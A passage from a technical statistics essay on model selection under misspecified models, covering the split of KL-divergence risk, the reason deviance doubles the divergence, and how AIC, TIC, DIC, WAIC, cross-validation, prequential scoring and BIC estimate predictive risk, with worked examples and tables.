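The first part is the loss from using the wrong family, which more data can't reduce. The second part is the loss from estimation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the running example, the first derivative of the log density is y − θ, so J = 2, and the second derivative is −1, so H = 1. The trace is 2, which gives 0.307 + 2/n again. The formula is exact here because the log density is quadratic in θ.

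Squared error has an analogous split that may be more familiar. Carnegie Mellon's *Error and Validation* divides the expected error of a fitted curve on new data into a constant from noise in the outcomes and the average squared gap between the true and fitted curves, which includes estimation variance. The noise constant corresponds to the term that depends only on g, which the KL divergence already subtracts.

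Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982) brought the behaviour of θ̂ under a wrong model into a single framework and added tests for misspecification. White called θ̂ a quasi-maximum-likelihood estimate because the likelihood it maximises may belong to the wrong model. As described earlier, θ̂ converges to θ*, and in large samples √n(θ̂ − θ*) is approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹JH⁻¹. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) credits this sandwich formula to Peter Huber's work of 1967 and notes other forms in papers by Godambe (1960) and Cox (1961).

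When the model is right, J equals H, the sandwich reduces to H⁻¹, and the trace is the number of parameters k. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) warns that when the model is wrong, the variance it implies can be far from the real one. In the running example, the model implies a variance of 0.1 for the mean of ten observations, but the real variance is 0.2. Because of this doubling, the one-parameter model has the same estimation loss as a correct model with two parameters.

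Mourtada and Gaïffas (2020), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, give the same loss due to estimation without the factor of two, as k/(2n) for a correct model and tr(JH⁻¹)/(2n) in general. They point out that the trace can be arbitrarily large. In the example, the trace would be 50 if g had variance 50 and the model assumed variance 1.

The trace can also be smaller than k. Suppose y is βx plus noise, with x = 1 for half of the observations and x = 3 for the other half. The model assumes a noise variance of 2 everywhere, which is correct only on average. If the variance is really 1 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 3, the regression formulas of Li, Wu and colleagues give a trace of 1.4. If the variances are swapped, the trace is 0.6, because the observations at x = 3, which affect the slope estimate most, are now the more precise ones. The wrong family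 adds 0.144 to the risk in both cases. With ten observations, the risks are 0.284 and 0.204.

### What the expansion assumes

Most of the conditions ensure that sample averages converge to their expected values. Roughly, the outcomes must be independent or only weakly dependent, and the log density must be a smooth function of θ whose derivatives are continuous and have finite averages under g. The data must also carry information about every parameter, so that H is invertible. If the forecaster plugs in a posterior mean instead of θ̂, the prior must be smooth and positive near θ*, so that its influence fades as data accumulate.

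There must also be a single best θ*, clearly better than values further away, and it must lie inside the permitted range, not on its edge. Suppose the forecaster in the running example doesn't allow θ to be negative. Then θ* = 0 is on the edge, and half of all samples give an estimate of exactly 0. Estimation adds 1/n to the risk instead of 2/n, so the formula overstates this term by a factor of two at every sample size.

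Textbook derivations show that the leftover terms in the expansion become small with high probability, and then assume that their average is small too. This doesn't follow, because very rare samples can have enormous losses. *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) controls the average by also assuming that the fourth moment of √n(θ̂ − θ*) stays bounded, along with similar bounds on the derivatives.

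The expansion can fail even for a correct model with one parameter. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7 and the forecaster uses the share of rainy days observed over n days as the forecast. The expansion gives a risk of 1/n. But with n = 10, all ten days are rainy with probability 0.028, and the forecast then gives dry weather a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Because this can happen with positive probability, the risk is infinite too. With n = 100, the probability that every day is rainy is about 3 in 10¹⁶, and the risk is still infinite. Restricting the forecast to probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 makes the risk finite.

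### When the better family loses

A larger family can't have a higher risk from misspecification than a smaller one inside it, but it usually has a higher risk from estimation. For example, if the true mean in the running example is 0.3 instead of 0, a model with variance 1 and its mean fixed at 0 estimates nothing, so its risk is 0.307 + 0.3² = 0.397 at every sample size. A model that also has variance 1 but estimates the mean has a risk of 0.307 + 2/n. The second family is closer to the truth, but with ten observations its risk is 0.507, which is higher than the first model's. Its risk is lower only when 2/n is below 0.09, which requires at least 23 observations.

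More generally, if the larger family lowers the first part of the risk by A and raises the trace by B, it has the lower risk once n exceeds B/A. A small real effect is therefore worth estimating only when there are enough data. Shalizi points out in *Model Selection* that even the true model may have so many free parameters that a simpler, systematically wrong one predicts better from limited data. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Model selection*, greater complexity eventually worsens the fit to the truth even when the models aren't nested.

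The running example gives a case of this in which the larger family is exactly right. Go back to a true mean of 0, and let a second forecaster estimate both the mean and the variance by maximum likelihood. This family contains g, so its first part is zero. Its trace is 2, the same as for the forecaster who fixes the variance at 1, so the expansion has the second forecaster ahead at every sample size. The exact risks are different:

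| Observations | Variance fixed at 1 (exact) | Mean and variance estimated (exact) | Mean and variance estimated (expansion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.707 | 1.506 | 0.400 |
| 7 | 0.593 | 0.670 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.557 | 0.517 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.351 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 0.347 | 0.044 | 0.040 |

With seven or fewer observations, the wrong model has lower risk than the right one. The estimated variance is sometimes far too small in samples this size, and the KL divergence is large when a forecast is much too narrow. With three or fewer observations, the second forecaster's risk is infinite. The expansion doesn't capture these effects because it is a large-sample approximation, and it is still off by almost half at n = 10.

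When no model family contains g, the best family keeps changing as the sample grows. Li, Wu and colleagues simulated outcomes around a logarithmic curve and fitted polynomials to them. With 100 observations, AIC selected a quadratic in 51 per cent of 1,000 simulated data sets and a cubic in 43 per cent. With 500 observations, it selected the quadratic in only 6 per cent.

The balance also depends on how the forecaster turns the model into a forecast, which is why the model and the forecasting method are chosen together. According to the large-sample formulas in the same paper, each parameter adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the expected loss of a posterior predictive for n replicate outcomes, and about 1 to that of a plug-in forecast if J is close to H. A parameter that reduces the loss from the wrong family by 0.8 over those n outcomes is therefore worth including with the posterior predictive but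 not with the plug-in forecast.

### What the average over data sets leaves out

The risk is a property of the forecasting procedure and is the same for every data set, but the loss depends on the one data set the forecaster has. In the running example with n = 10, the risk is 0.507, and the loss is below that in about 68 per cent of data sets. The median loss is 0.398, but one data set in twenty gives a loss above 1.07.

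A bad draw is hard to recognise from the data alone. A sample with a mean of 1 looks much like an ordinary sample from a distribution centred on 1, and only someone who knows that the true mean is 0 can see that the forecast is poor. A Bayesian could instead hold the data fixed and average over beliefs about g, which evaluates the forecast made from those data. But those beliefs have to cover densities outside the model, or the Bayesian will be assuming that the model is right.

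Each candidate's risk is also calculated as if the forecaster used that candidate on every data set. A forecaster who picks a model after looking at the data uses a quadratic on some data sets and a cubic on others. This procedure has its own risk, which can be higher than that of either model if the forecaster tends to choose the wrong one on data sets that give bad estimates.

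## Why is the divergence multiplied by two?

The factor of two does not change any ranking, because multiplying every loss by a positive constant multiplies every risk by the same constant. Burnham and Anderson (2002) make this point about AIC, which is −2 times a corrected log likelihood. They note that multiplying by −0.17, −34 or −51.3 instead would select the same model.

The factor of two is therefore a choice of unit. Statisticians have given several reasons for it, and the best-known reason is the weakest when the model is wrong.

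### Akaike's choice

Hirotugu Akaike put the factor into the distance itself, in the 1973 paper that introduced AIC. De Leeuw (2011), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, a commentary that shares its title with Akaike's paper, reconstructs the argument. Let θ₀ be the true parameter value and t the ratio of a rival's density to the true density at the outcome. Akaike wanted a function Φ(t) whose average under the truth would measure how far the rival is from θ₀. For a rival close to θ₀,

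$$E[\Phi(t)]\approx\Phi(1)+\tfrac12\Phi''(1)\,(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}I\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where I is the Fisher information, the matrix that H and J both equal when the model is right. For this to behave like a distance, Φ(1) must be zero and Φ″(1) must be positive. Akaike then chose Φ(t) = −2 ln t. Its second derivative at 1 is 2, which cancels the ½, and its average is twice the KL divergence.

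The commentary says that Akaike reached this choice "somewhat mysteriously", which seems fair. The function (t − 1)² also meets both conditions and has the same second derivative at 1, so it gives nearly the same distance near θ₀ but a very different one far away. The logarithm therefore needs a separate justification. De Leeuw's is that it adds up over independent observations, which is true with or without the factor of two.

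The criterion that came out of the paper was

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\ln L(\hat\theta)+2k,$$

where L(θ̂) is the maximised likelihood and k the number of parameters. Burnham and Anderson put the phrase "taking historical reasons into account" in quotation marks beside this definition. A few pages later they explain it: minus twice the log of a ratio of two maximised likelihoods is known to follow a chi-square distribution in large samples, under certain conditions. When Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, returned to the subject, they kept "historical reasons" and left out the explanation.

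Akaike gave the same reason in an encyclopedia entry written in 2009, *Akaike's Information Criterion* (Akaike, 2011). He first presents the log likelihood as a measure of closeness to the truth, then corrects it for the number of parameters. He introduces the coefficient −2 last, saying that it makes the result "similar to the familiar chi-square statistic" used to test how many parameters a model needs.

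Doubling let people use the chi-square tables they already had, instead of needing new ones for half a chi-square variable. Suppose that two extra parameters raise the log likelihood by 3, so that twice the gain is 6. If the smaller model is right, twice the gain follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 6 about 5 per cent of the time.

*Prediction and Entropy*, a paper in the collection *A Celebration of Statistics*, explains what it calls "the magic number 2" by treating statistics as prediction and using entropy to measure a fitted model. Such an argument can explain why the correction to the log likelihood is k rather than, say, k/2 or 3k, but not why people double both the log likelihood and the correction.

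### The deviance scale

The factor of two is now also a reporting convention. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, define the deviance as −2 times the log density that the fitted model gives to the data, and they too attribute its use in information criteria to history. According to Stata's *IC note*, this statistical package calculates both AIC and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) from −2 ln L, adding a penalty of 2k for AIC and k ln n for BIC.

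Doubling the divergence puts the risk in units of deviance. Cavanaugh and Neath (2019), in *The Akaike information criterion*, express twice the KL divergence as the model's average deviance on new data minus that of the truth, so if two models' risks differ by 4, their average deviances on new data also differ by 4.

### The half that the two removes

A better reason for the factor of two is that it cancels the ½ in the second-order expansion of the divergence, so each parameter of a correct model adds 1/n to the risk instead of 1/(2n). That ½ comes from Taylor's formula, whether or not the model is correct.

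Normal densities contain the same ½ in their exponent. If the truth and the forecast are both normal with known variance σ² and have means μ and m, the log ratio of their densities at y is

$$\ln\frac{g(y)}{p(y)}=\frac{(y-m)^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Under the truth, (y − m)² averages σ² + (μ − m)² and (y − μ)² averages σ², so

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(g,p)=\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

When a forecast has the right variance, doubling the divergence makes it equal to the squared error of the centre, measured in standard deviations. A forecast whose centre is off by one standard deviation gets a loss of 1, and one off by two gets a loss of 4. The floor of 0.307 in the running example is therefore as bad as having the right variance with the centre 0.55 standard deviations off, because 0.55² is about 0.307.

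In a regression with known noise variance, the deviance is the sum of squared residuals divided by σ², plus a constant. AIC then ranks models the same way as Mallows's C_p, an older criterion for choosing regression variables. De Leeuw notes that Akaike pointed out this equivalence. If the variance is unknown but constant, AIC becomes n ln σ̂² + 2k up to a constant, where σ̂² is the average squared residual and k is the number of parameters, including the variance. With 100 observations, an extra coefficient must reduce σ̂² by more than about 2 per cent to lower AIC.

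Twice the divergence can still be read partly as a squared error when the model's variance is wrong. In the running example, the loss of a plug-in forecast is 0.307 + ȳ², where ȳ² is the squared error of the forecast's centre divided by the variance that the model assumes.

### The chi-square reason under a wrong model

The likelihood-ratio statistic compares the log likelihood ℓ at the estimate with its value at the pseudo-true parameter. When the model is right, it follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom in large samples. When the model is wrong,

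$$2\left[\ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\theta^*)\right]\approx n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\approx\lambda_1Z_1^2+\dots+\lambda_kZ_k^2,$$

where the Z's are independent standard normal variables and the weights λ are the eigenvalues of JH⁻¹. The formula follows from the sandwich covariance of θ̂. Each weight is the ratio of the estimate's real variance to the variance that the model implies, in one of k directions. When J equals H, every weight is 1 and the sum is an ordinary chi-square.

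John Kent published the weighted form in 1982, and Quang Vuong extended it in 1989 to comparisons between two models that may both be wrong. Hansen (2021), in *Criterion-Based Inference Without the Information Equality*, lists some ways real data depart from the ordinary case: noise whose variance changes with the explanatory variables, correlation over time, and dependence within clusters. Gelman and colleagues add that for mixture models and some other overparameterised models, the deviance need not converge to a chi-square.

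The running example has one parameter, with J = 2 and H = 1, so its single weight is 2. Since ȳ has variance 2/n, the statistic nȳ² is distributed exactly as twice a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. Its mean is 2 instead of 1. A test that uses the ordinary 5 per cent threshold of 3.84 rejects the true mean of 0 in about 17 per cent of data sets.

In this example the log likelihood ratio, nȳ²/2, follows a standard chi-square without being doubled, so Akaike's reason would favour a factor of one. With more parameters there may be no suitable factor. For example, if the weights are 2 and 0.5, the sum has mean 2.5 and variance 8.5, but a chi-square with two degrees of freedom rescaled to the same mean has variance 6.25.

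Burnham and Anderson describe a common repair for count data. Canada geese often mate for life, and a pair behaves almost like a single individual. If 200 geese live or die strictly in pairs, a survival model that treats them as independent counts every fate twice. The remedy is to estimate the variance inflation, ĉ, and divide the log likelihood by it:

$$-\frac{2\ln L(\hat\theta)}{\hat c}+2k.$$

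With ĉ = 2, the multiplier of the log likelihood is −1. This does change rankings, because the adjustment does not change the penalty. An extra parameter now improves the score only if it raises the log likelihood by more than 2, compared with more than 1 under AIC. Burnham and Anderson expect ĉ to stay below about 4 if the model's structure is acceptable, and take values of 6 to 10 as a sign that the structure is part of the cause.

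### Where the factor matters in practice

A penalty of k on the log likelihood becomes 2k when the log likelihood is multiplied by −2. Burnham and Anderson report that some researchers took the 2 in the penalty to be arbitrary and proposed replacing it with other numbers, without seeing that it comes from this scaling. Suppose that an extra parameter raises the log likelihood by 0.8. AIC gets worse by 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the parameter is left out. Someone who combines −2 ln L with a penalty of k would see an improvement of 0.6 and include the parameter.

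Under a correct model, AIC includes a parameter with no real effect in about 16 per cent of large samples, and the mistaken version includes it in about 32 per cent. With the wrong variance in the running example, AIC also errs in 32 per cent of data sets, even with the correct formula, by choosing to estimate the mean rather than fix it at its true value of 0.

Bayesian software often reports the expected log predictive density, the average log density that the posterior predictive gives to new data. Higher values are better, and unlike AIC, it has no factor of two. Multiplying the total for n observations by −2 puts it on the deviance scale. An AIC of 3,380 corresponds to −1,690, so a rival model with an expected log predictive density of −1,688 is ahead by 4 on the deviance scale. This conversion also doubles standard errors. The two measures still differ after conversion because AIC is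 based on the plug-in predictive, while the Bayesian figure is usually based on the posterior predictive.

Constants can cause larger errors than the factor of two. The regression shortcut n ln σ̂² + 2k leaves out n(ln 2π + 1), which is about 284 for 100 observations. If one model were scored with the shortcut and another with the full formula, the omitted term would hide the real difference between them.

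The table converts between scales, for single observations and for whole samples.

| Quantity | Nats | Bits | Deviance scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nat | 1 | 1.443 | 2 |
| One bit | 0.693 | 1 | 1.386 |
| Floor in the running example, per observation | 0.153 | 0.221 | 0.307 |
| The same floor, sample of 10 | 1.53 | 2.21 | 3.07 |
| The same floor, sample of 100 | 15.3 | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| AIC difference of 10, whole sample | 5 | 7.21 | 10 |
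| AIC difference of 10, per observation if n = 100 | 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.1 |

AIC is a total for the sample, so its differences tend to grow with n even when the forecasts stay the same. In an example from Burnham and Anderson, the true distribution is gamma and the candidates have fixed parameters. The divergence is 0.0462 nats per observation for a Weibull distribution and 0.0601 for an inverse Gaussian. On the deviance scale, which doubles the gap, the difference is 0.028 per observation, so it takes about 360 observations for the expected difference to reach 10. A difference of 10 over 100 observations means that the better model gave each outcome about 5 per cent more density, as a geometric average after the penalty. Over 10,000 observations it means about 0.05 per cent more. The evidence for the better model is equally strong in both cases, but the second improvement would hardly matter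 to a user of the forecasts.

A difference of Δ on the deviance scale corresponds to a ratio of e^(Δ/2). For Δ = 10 that is e⁵, or about 148, whereas forgetting to halve Δ gives e¹⁰, about 22,000. If the models have the same number of parameters, this is the ratio of their maximised likelihoods; otherwise it includes the penalties. Burnham and Anderson suggest, as a rough guide, that models within 2 of the best have substantial support (a ratio of up to 2.7), those 4 to 7 behind have considerably less (7.4 to 33), and those more than 10 behind have essentially none (above 148).

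These ratios are calculated from the model's own variance, so they can mislead when that variance is wrong. Suppose that two models fix the mean at 0 and at 1, both with variance 1, when the true variance is 2, and that ten observations average exactly 1. The difference is 10, and the data seem to favour a mean of 1 by 148 to 1. With the correct variance, the ratio is only e^2.5, or about 12 to 1. When the true mean is 0, about 13 in 1,000 such samples have an average of 1 or more, while the models with variance 1 imply fewer than one in 1,000.

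## How can the risk be estimated when the true density is unknown?

The risk is an average under g, and the forecaster has only a sample from g. A sample is enough to estimate the average deviance on new data, because the forecaster can calculate the forecast's density at each observed outcome. The other term, E[2 ln g(y_rep)], is harder to estimate because the forecaster doesn't know the value of g at those outcomes. This term cancels when forecasters compare candidates, so they usually estimate only the differences in risk.

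One can estimate the missing term by first estimating g with a flexible method. Lee and Park (2006), in *Estimation of Kullback–Leibler divergence by local likelihood*, tried this with a normal model of variance 1, as in the running example, and outcomes from a skewed distribution. The divergence from that distribution to the closest member of the model is 0.034 nats. With 400 observations, the better of their two estimators had a typical error of about 0.020 nats, even though they used the true answer to choose the best amount of smoothing. When the model was exactly right, the typical error was 0.025 nats. An estimate this noisy can detect only a badly wrong model.

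### Why the fitted data understate the risk

The simplest estimate of the average deviance on new data is the deviance on the data used for fitting. This estimate is too low on average, by an amount called the optimism. We can find its size by comparing both deviances with the deviance at the pseudo-true value θ*. The expected deviance at θ* is the same on the fitted data and on replicate data because θ* doesn't depend on any sample.

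On the fitted data, the estimate θ̂ has a lower deviance than θ*, because maximum likelihood picks the value with the lowest deviance. The difference is the likelihood-ratio statistic from the previous section, which averages tr(JH⁻¹), the sum of its weights. On replicate data, θ̂ has a higher expected deviance than θ*, because θ* is the best value for new outcomes. The increase is the cost of estimation, which averages tr(JH⁻¹)/n per outcome and so tr(JH⁻¹) over n outcomes. Adding the two gives

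$$E\left[-2\ln p(y_{rep}\mid\hat\theta)\right]\approx E\left[-2\ln p(y\mid\hat\theta)\right]+\underbrace{\mathrm{tr}(JH^{-1})}_{\text{fitting}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{tr}(JH^{-1})}_{\text{predicting}}.$$

In the running example with ten observations, the expected deviance is 36.38 at θ̂ on the fitted data, 38.38 at θ* on either the fitted or the replicate data, and 40.38 at θ̂ on the replicate data. Each value is higher than the previous one by 2, the value of the trace, so the optimism, which is the difference between the first and last values, is 4.

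In their note on AIC and TIC, Li and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation goes to zero as n grows. Their proof also covers weakly dependent data, such as a time series whose distant values are nearly independent. With dependent data, J has to include the covariances between observations. In the example of the geese that live or die in pairs, the covariance within each pair doubles J, so an estimate that treats the birds as independent would be about half the correct value.

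### AIC and TIC

When the model is right, J equals H, the trace is the number of parameters k, and the optimism is 2k. Adding this to the deviance gives AIC. In the general case the forecaster has to estimate the trace from the data, which gives the criterion that Kei Takeuchi published in 1976, known as TIC:

$$\mathrm{TIC}=-2\ln L(\hat\theta)+2\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat J\hat H^{-1}).$$

Here Ĵ is the sample variance of the first derivatives of the log density at θ̂, and Ĥ is minus the average second derivative.

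In the running example, AIC adds a penalty of 2, but the correct penalty is 4. Using AIC leads to estimating an unnecessary mean in 32 per cent of data sets, and a penalty of 4 would reduce this to 16 per cent.

Textbooks often justify AIC for models that are a "good approximation" to the truth. In their 2025 paper on DIC, Li and colleagues make this precise by requiring the difference between J and H to vanish as n grows. They give the example of a regression that omits a variable whose true coefficient is proportional to 1/√n. The running example does not meet this condition, because J stays at 2 and H at 1 however large the sample is.

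But AIC often does well when the condition fails. Cavanaugh and Neath call it "somewhat surprising" that AIC chooses the best-predicting model in large samples even when every candidate is wrong, since the derivation assumes that the model contains the truth. One reason is that the error in AIC's penalty, 2 tr(JH⁻¹) − 2k, does not grow with the sample size, while the difference in fit between two families does. If one family's floor is lower by 0.1 per observation, its advantage at n = 200 is 20, which easily outweighs an error of 2 in the penalty. The error matters when candidates fit almost equally well, as nested models often do.

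AIC can also be far off in small samples even when the model is right. Cavanaugh and Neath warn that AIC is much too low when k is around n/2, and may then favour the largest candidate. For a correct normal regression with k parameters, including the variance, the exact optimism is 2kn/(n − k − 1), whereas AIC adds 2k. With 20 observations and 10 parameters, the exact optimism is about 44, but AIC adds 20.

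TIC, by contrast, is right on average in large samples but noisy in small ones. In the running example, the estimated trace is the sample variance with divisor n. With ten observations, it averages 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.85. In one sample in six it is below 1, so TIC adds less than AIC does.

The noise is worse when the trace depends on higher moments. In *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, Kitagawa (2025) fitted a normal model with unknown mean and variance to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. The trace is ½(1 + κ), where κ is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. It equals 2 for normal data (κ = 3) and 3.5 for Laplace data (κ = 6). Kitagawa found the true optimism by simulating up to 100 million data sets. The table gives the average amount each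 method adds to the deviance.

| Observations | True optimism | AIC | TIC, exact trace | TIC, estimated trace | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.75 | 4 | 7 | 5.19 | 6.87 |
| 100 | 7.15 | 4 | 7 | 6.33 | 6.66 |
| 400 | 7.03 | 4 | 7 | 6.80 | 6.86 |
| 1,600 | 7.00 | 4 | 7 | 6.95 | 6.96 |

With 25 observations, the estimated trace corrected only about a third of AIC's shortfall. The fourth moment comes mostly from rare extreme outcomes, which small samples usually lack. Its estimate averaged 5.31 with a variance of 75, so the standard deviation was larger than the mean. The bootstrap, which refits the model to data sets resampled from the original and measures the optimism directly, came closer.

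Some statisticians therefore prefer AIC even for models they know to be wrong. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2022) notes that AIC is sometimes the better choice because it takes little computation and varies less. In very large models, H is too big to invert, so *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) approximates the trace from the diagonal entries of the two matrices. Some models have no TIC. Kitagawa points out that the Laplace log density has a kink at its centre and is straight on either side, so its second derivative with respect to the location parameter is zero and H has no inverse.

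### DIC and its version for wrong models

Bayesians often fit models by drawing many values of θ from the posterior, and may never calculate a maximum likelihood estimate. DIC uses these draws. If D(θ) is the deviance at θ, D̄ its average over the posterior, and θ̄ the posterior mean, then

$$P_D=\bar D-D(\bar\theta),\qquad \mathrm{DIC}=D(\bar\theta)+2P_D.$$

P_D is the effective number of parameters. In the running example with a flat prior, it is 1 for every data set, so DIC equals AIC. An informative prior lowers it. With a prior equivalent to ten observations and ten actual observations, P_D is 0.5, because the data receive only half the weight in the posterior mean.

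The main theorem of the 2025 paper on DIC is that, as n grows,

$$E\left[-2\ln p(y_{rep}\mid\bar\theta)\right]-E[\mathrm{DIC}]\to 0.$$

DIC therefore estimates the risk of the plug-in forecast that uses the posterior mean, up to the term that depends only on g. The proof makes ten assumptions, including that the log density and the prior have eight derivatives and that J approaches H. Because of this last assumption, DIC fails for wrong models in the same way as AIC. In the running example, it adds 2 instead of 4.

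Li, Yu and Zeng (2020), in *Deviance information criterion for latent variable models and misspecified models*, proposed a version that drops the requirement. It replaces P_D with

$$P_M=\mathrm{tr}\left\{n\,\hat J(\bar\theta)\,V\right\},$$

where V is the posterior covariance matrix of θ. The posterior covariance is approximately H⁻¹/n in large samples whether or not the model is right, so P_M estimates tr(JH⁻¹). In the running example V is 1/n, and P_M is the sample variance again. The criterion, DIC_M, is thus a Bayesian counterpart of TIC and is just as noisy.

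Both versions rely on the posterior mean being a sensible value of θ. Suppose the model for the outcomes is normal with mean |θ| and variance 1, and ten observations average 3. The posterior has peaks at θ = 3 and θ = −3, so its mean is 0, where the model fits badly. P_D is then −89, and DIC makes the model look far better than it is. Mixture models can have the same problem, because swapping the labels of the components leaves the likelihood unchanged.

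Latent variables, which are unobserved quantities such as each day's volatility, cause a different problem. Some software calculates DIC as if these variables were parameters. The number of parameters then grows with the sample, so the large-sample theory doesn't apply, and Li and colleagues show that this undermines the justification for DIC. They propose another version that averages over the latent variables.

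### Leaving observations out

Cross-validation estimates the risk without using J or H. In the leave-one-out form, the forecaster fits the model to all but one observation, records the log score for the omitted observation, and repeats this for each observation. Twice the sum of these scores estimates the average deviance on n new outcomes.

In the running example, leaving out yᵢ corrects the optimism by moving the sample mean away from yᵢ, which increases the distance between them by a factor of n/(n − 1). The squared distances therefore grow by a factor of about 1 + 2/n, and their sum increases by about twice the sample variance, which is what TIC adds. With ten observations, the leave-one-out deviance averages 40.60, slightly more than the target of 40.38 because each forecast uses nine observations instead of ten.

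Writers usually trace the link between cross-validation and information criteria to a 1977 paper by Mervyn Stone, and often describe it as an equivalence with AIC. That equivalence holds when the model is right, but Shibata's *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection* shows that the equivalence with TIC is more general. According to *The asymptotic effect of tuning parameters* (Dæhlen, Hjort and Haff, 2026), Stone gave only an informal argument, which later books repeated. The 2026 paper gives a proof that also covers fitting methods other than maximum likelihood and scores other than the one used for fitting.

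A Bayesian can score each observation under the posterior predictive distribution given the other observations. Refitting the model n times may take too long, but the draws from a single fit are enough, because the predictive density of yᵢ given the rest is 1 divided by the posterior average of 1/p(yᵢ|θ). This average becomes unstable when one observation strongly influences the posterior, because a few draws then dominate it. Software often smooths the largest terms and warns the user when smoothing doesn't help.

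The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2010, also needs only one fit. It starts from the posterior predictive density of each observation in the fitted data and adds a penalty:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid y)+2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid y}\left[\ln p(y_i\mid\theta)\right].$$

The variance measures how much the log density of yᵢ changes from one posterior draw to the next. In the running example, these variances add up to the sample variance plus 1/(2n). Unlike DIC's penalty, this one therefore accounts for the error in the model's variance. A posterior with two modes also causes no problem, because WAIC doesn't use the posterior mean.

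The table gives the average of each estimate in the running example with ten observations and a flat prior.

| Method | Forecast it evaluates | Average estimate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviance on fitted data | Plug-in | 36.38 | 40.38 |
| AIC and DIC | Plug-in | 38.38 | 40.38 |
| TIC and DIC_M | Plug-in | 39.98 | 40.38 |
| Leave-one-out | Plug-in | 40.60 | 40.38 |
| WAIC | Posterior predictive | 39.40 | 39.33 |
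| Leave-one-out | Posterior predictive | 39.43 | 39.33 |

The targets differ because the posterior predictive is a different forecast and has a lower risk here. Li and colleagues, among others, have designed further criteria for particular predictive distributions.

Cross-validation also requires a decision about what counts as new data. Gelman and colleagues discuss grouped models, where the next outcome may come from an existing group or a new one. If the data are exam results from 20 schools, leaving out one pupil tests forecasts for new pupils at those schools, while leaving out a whole school tests forecasts for other schools. The best model can differ between these two tasks. In a time series, leaving out a single quarter lets the forecaster use the quarters before and after it. For series with short-range dependence, Gelman and colleagues mention leaving out a block of neighbouring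 observations as well.

### Scoring forecasts in time order

For data that arrive in sequence there is a more natural method, which Philip Dawid called prequential (from "predictive" and "sequential") in 1984. The forecaster fits the model to the outcomes so far, issues a forecast for the next one, records its log score, and moves on. The total after n outcomes is

$$-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\ln p(y_{i+1}\mid y_1,\dots,y_i).$$

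Each forecast is made without using the outcome it predicts, so the total score needs no correction for optimism. Dawid's principle was that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed. A grader can therefore compare two forecasters without knowing what models they used, or whether they used any.

This matters for a basic objection to the approach. The risk is an average over data sets that g could have produced, but many data sets weren't drawn from any such density. For example, the United States has one history of inflation, and no mechanism could draw a second one. If g doesn't exist, it seems the KL divergence from g can't measure anything.

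The realised difference in log score between two forecasters can be calculated without knowing the true density g. It can still be interpreted as a bettor's gain or a saving in code length, because both depend only on the forecasts and the outcomes.

If g doesn't exist, the floor of 0.307 in the running example has no meaning, because it is a distance from g. The claim that the better forecaster will stay ahead also needs an assumption that connects past outcomes with future ones. A stable g is the simplest such assumption, but it is enough for the average difference in log score to converge. I think this answers the objection for comparisons between forecasts. But statements about how far a model is from the truth need something like the reading of Jewson and colleagues, in which g is the density that a decision maker would write down after unlimited reflection.

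### What BIC estimates

Prequential scoring also explains how BIC differs from AIC. The product of a Bayesian's one-step-ahead densities is the marginal likelihood, the density that the model and its prior assigned to the whole data set before any of it arrived. BIC, which adds k ln n to the deviance, approximates minus twice the log marginal likelihood. The approximation, which Li and colleagues describe in their work on big data, drops every term that doesn't grow with n, including the prior.

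BIC describes how well the model would have forecast the data from the beginning, including the early forecasts made with very little data. AIC estimates how well the model will forecast n new outcomes using all the current data. In the running example, the expected deviance of a posterior predictive based on i observations is ln(1 + 1/i) higher than that of the forecast at θ*. Summing this difference from i = 1 to n − 1 gives exactly ln n, which is BIC's penalty for one parameter.

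When the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as n grows. Li and colleagues write that it isn't clear what the model chosen by BIC achieves when every candidate is wrong. In large samples, BIC selects the family closest to g in KL divergence, because that family's advantage in log likelihood grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds any difference in penalties, which is of order ln n. If several families share the same closest density, as nested families can, BIC selects the one with the fewest parameters. If several families are equally close to g but their closest densities differ, chance differences in log likelihood grow like √n and outweigh the penalties, so the choice varies from sample to sample.

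AIC and BIC can select different forecasts in samples of moderate size. Suppose that the true mean in the running example is 0.1 and we can either fix the mean at 0 or estimate it. Estimating it gives the lower risk when there are more than 200 observations. With 500 observations, BIC selects the estimated mean in 43 per cent of data sets and AIC does so in 72 per cent. If the true mean is exactly 0, BIC wrongly selects the estimated mean in 8 per cent of data sets of 500 observations, and less often in larger ones. AIC does so in 32 per cent of data sets of any size.

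Li and colleagues compared AIC and BIC on polynomials fitted to a logarithmic curve, which none of the candidates matches exactly. With 500 observations, AIC selected 4.5 coefficients on average and BIC 3.7. With 100,000 observations, the averages were 7.9 and 7.0, so BIC added coefficients at larger sample sizes than AIC did. Cavanaugh and Neath reasonably recommend AIC for prediction and BIC for describing which factors matter most.

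### When is a difference real?

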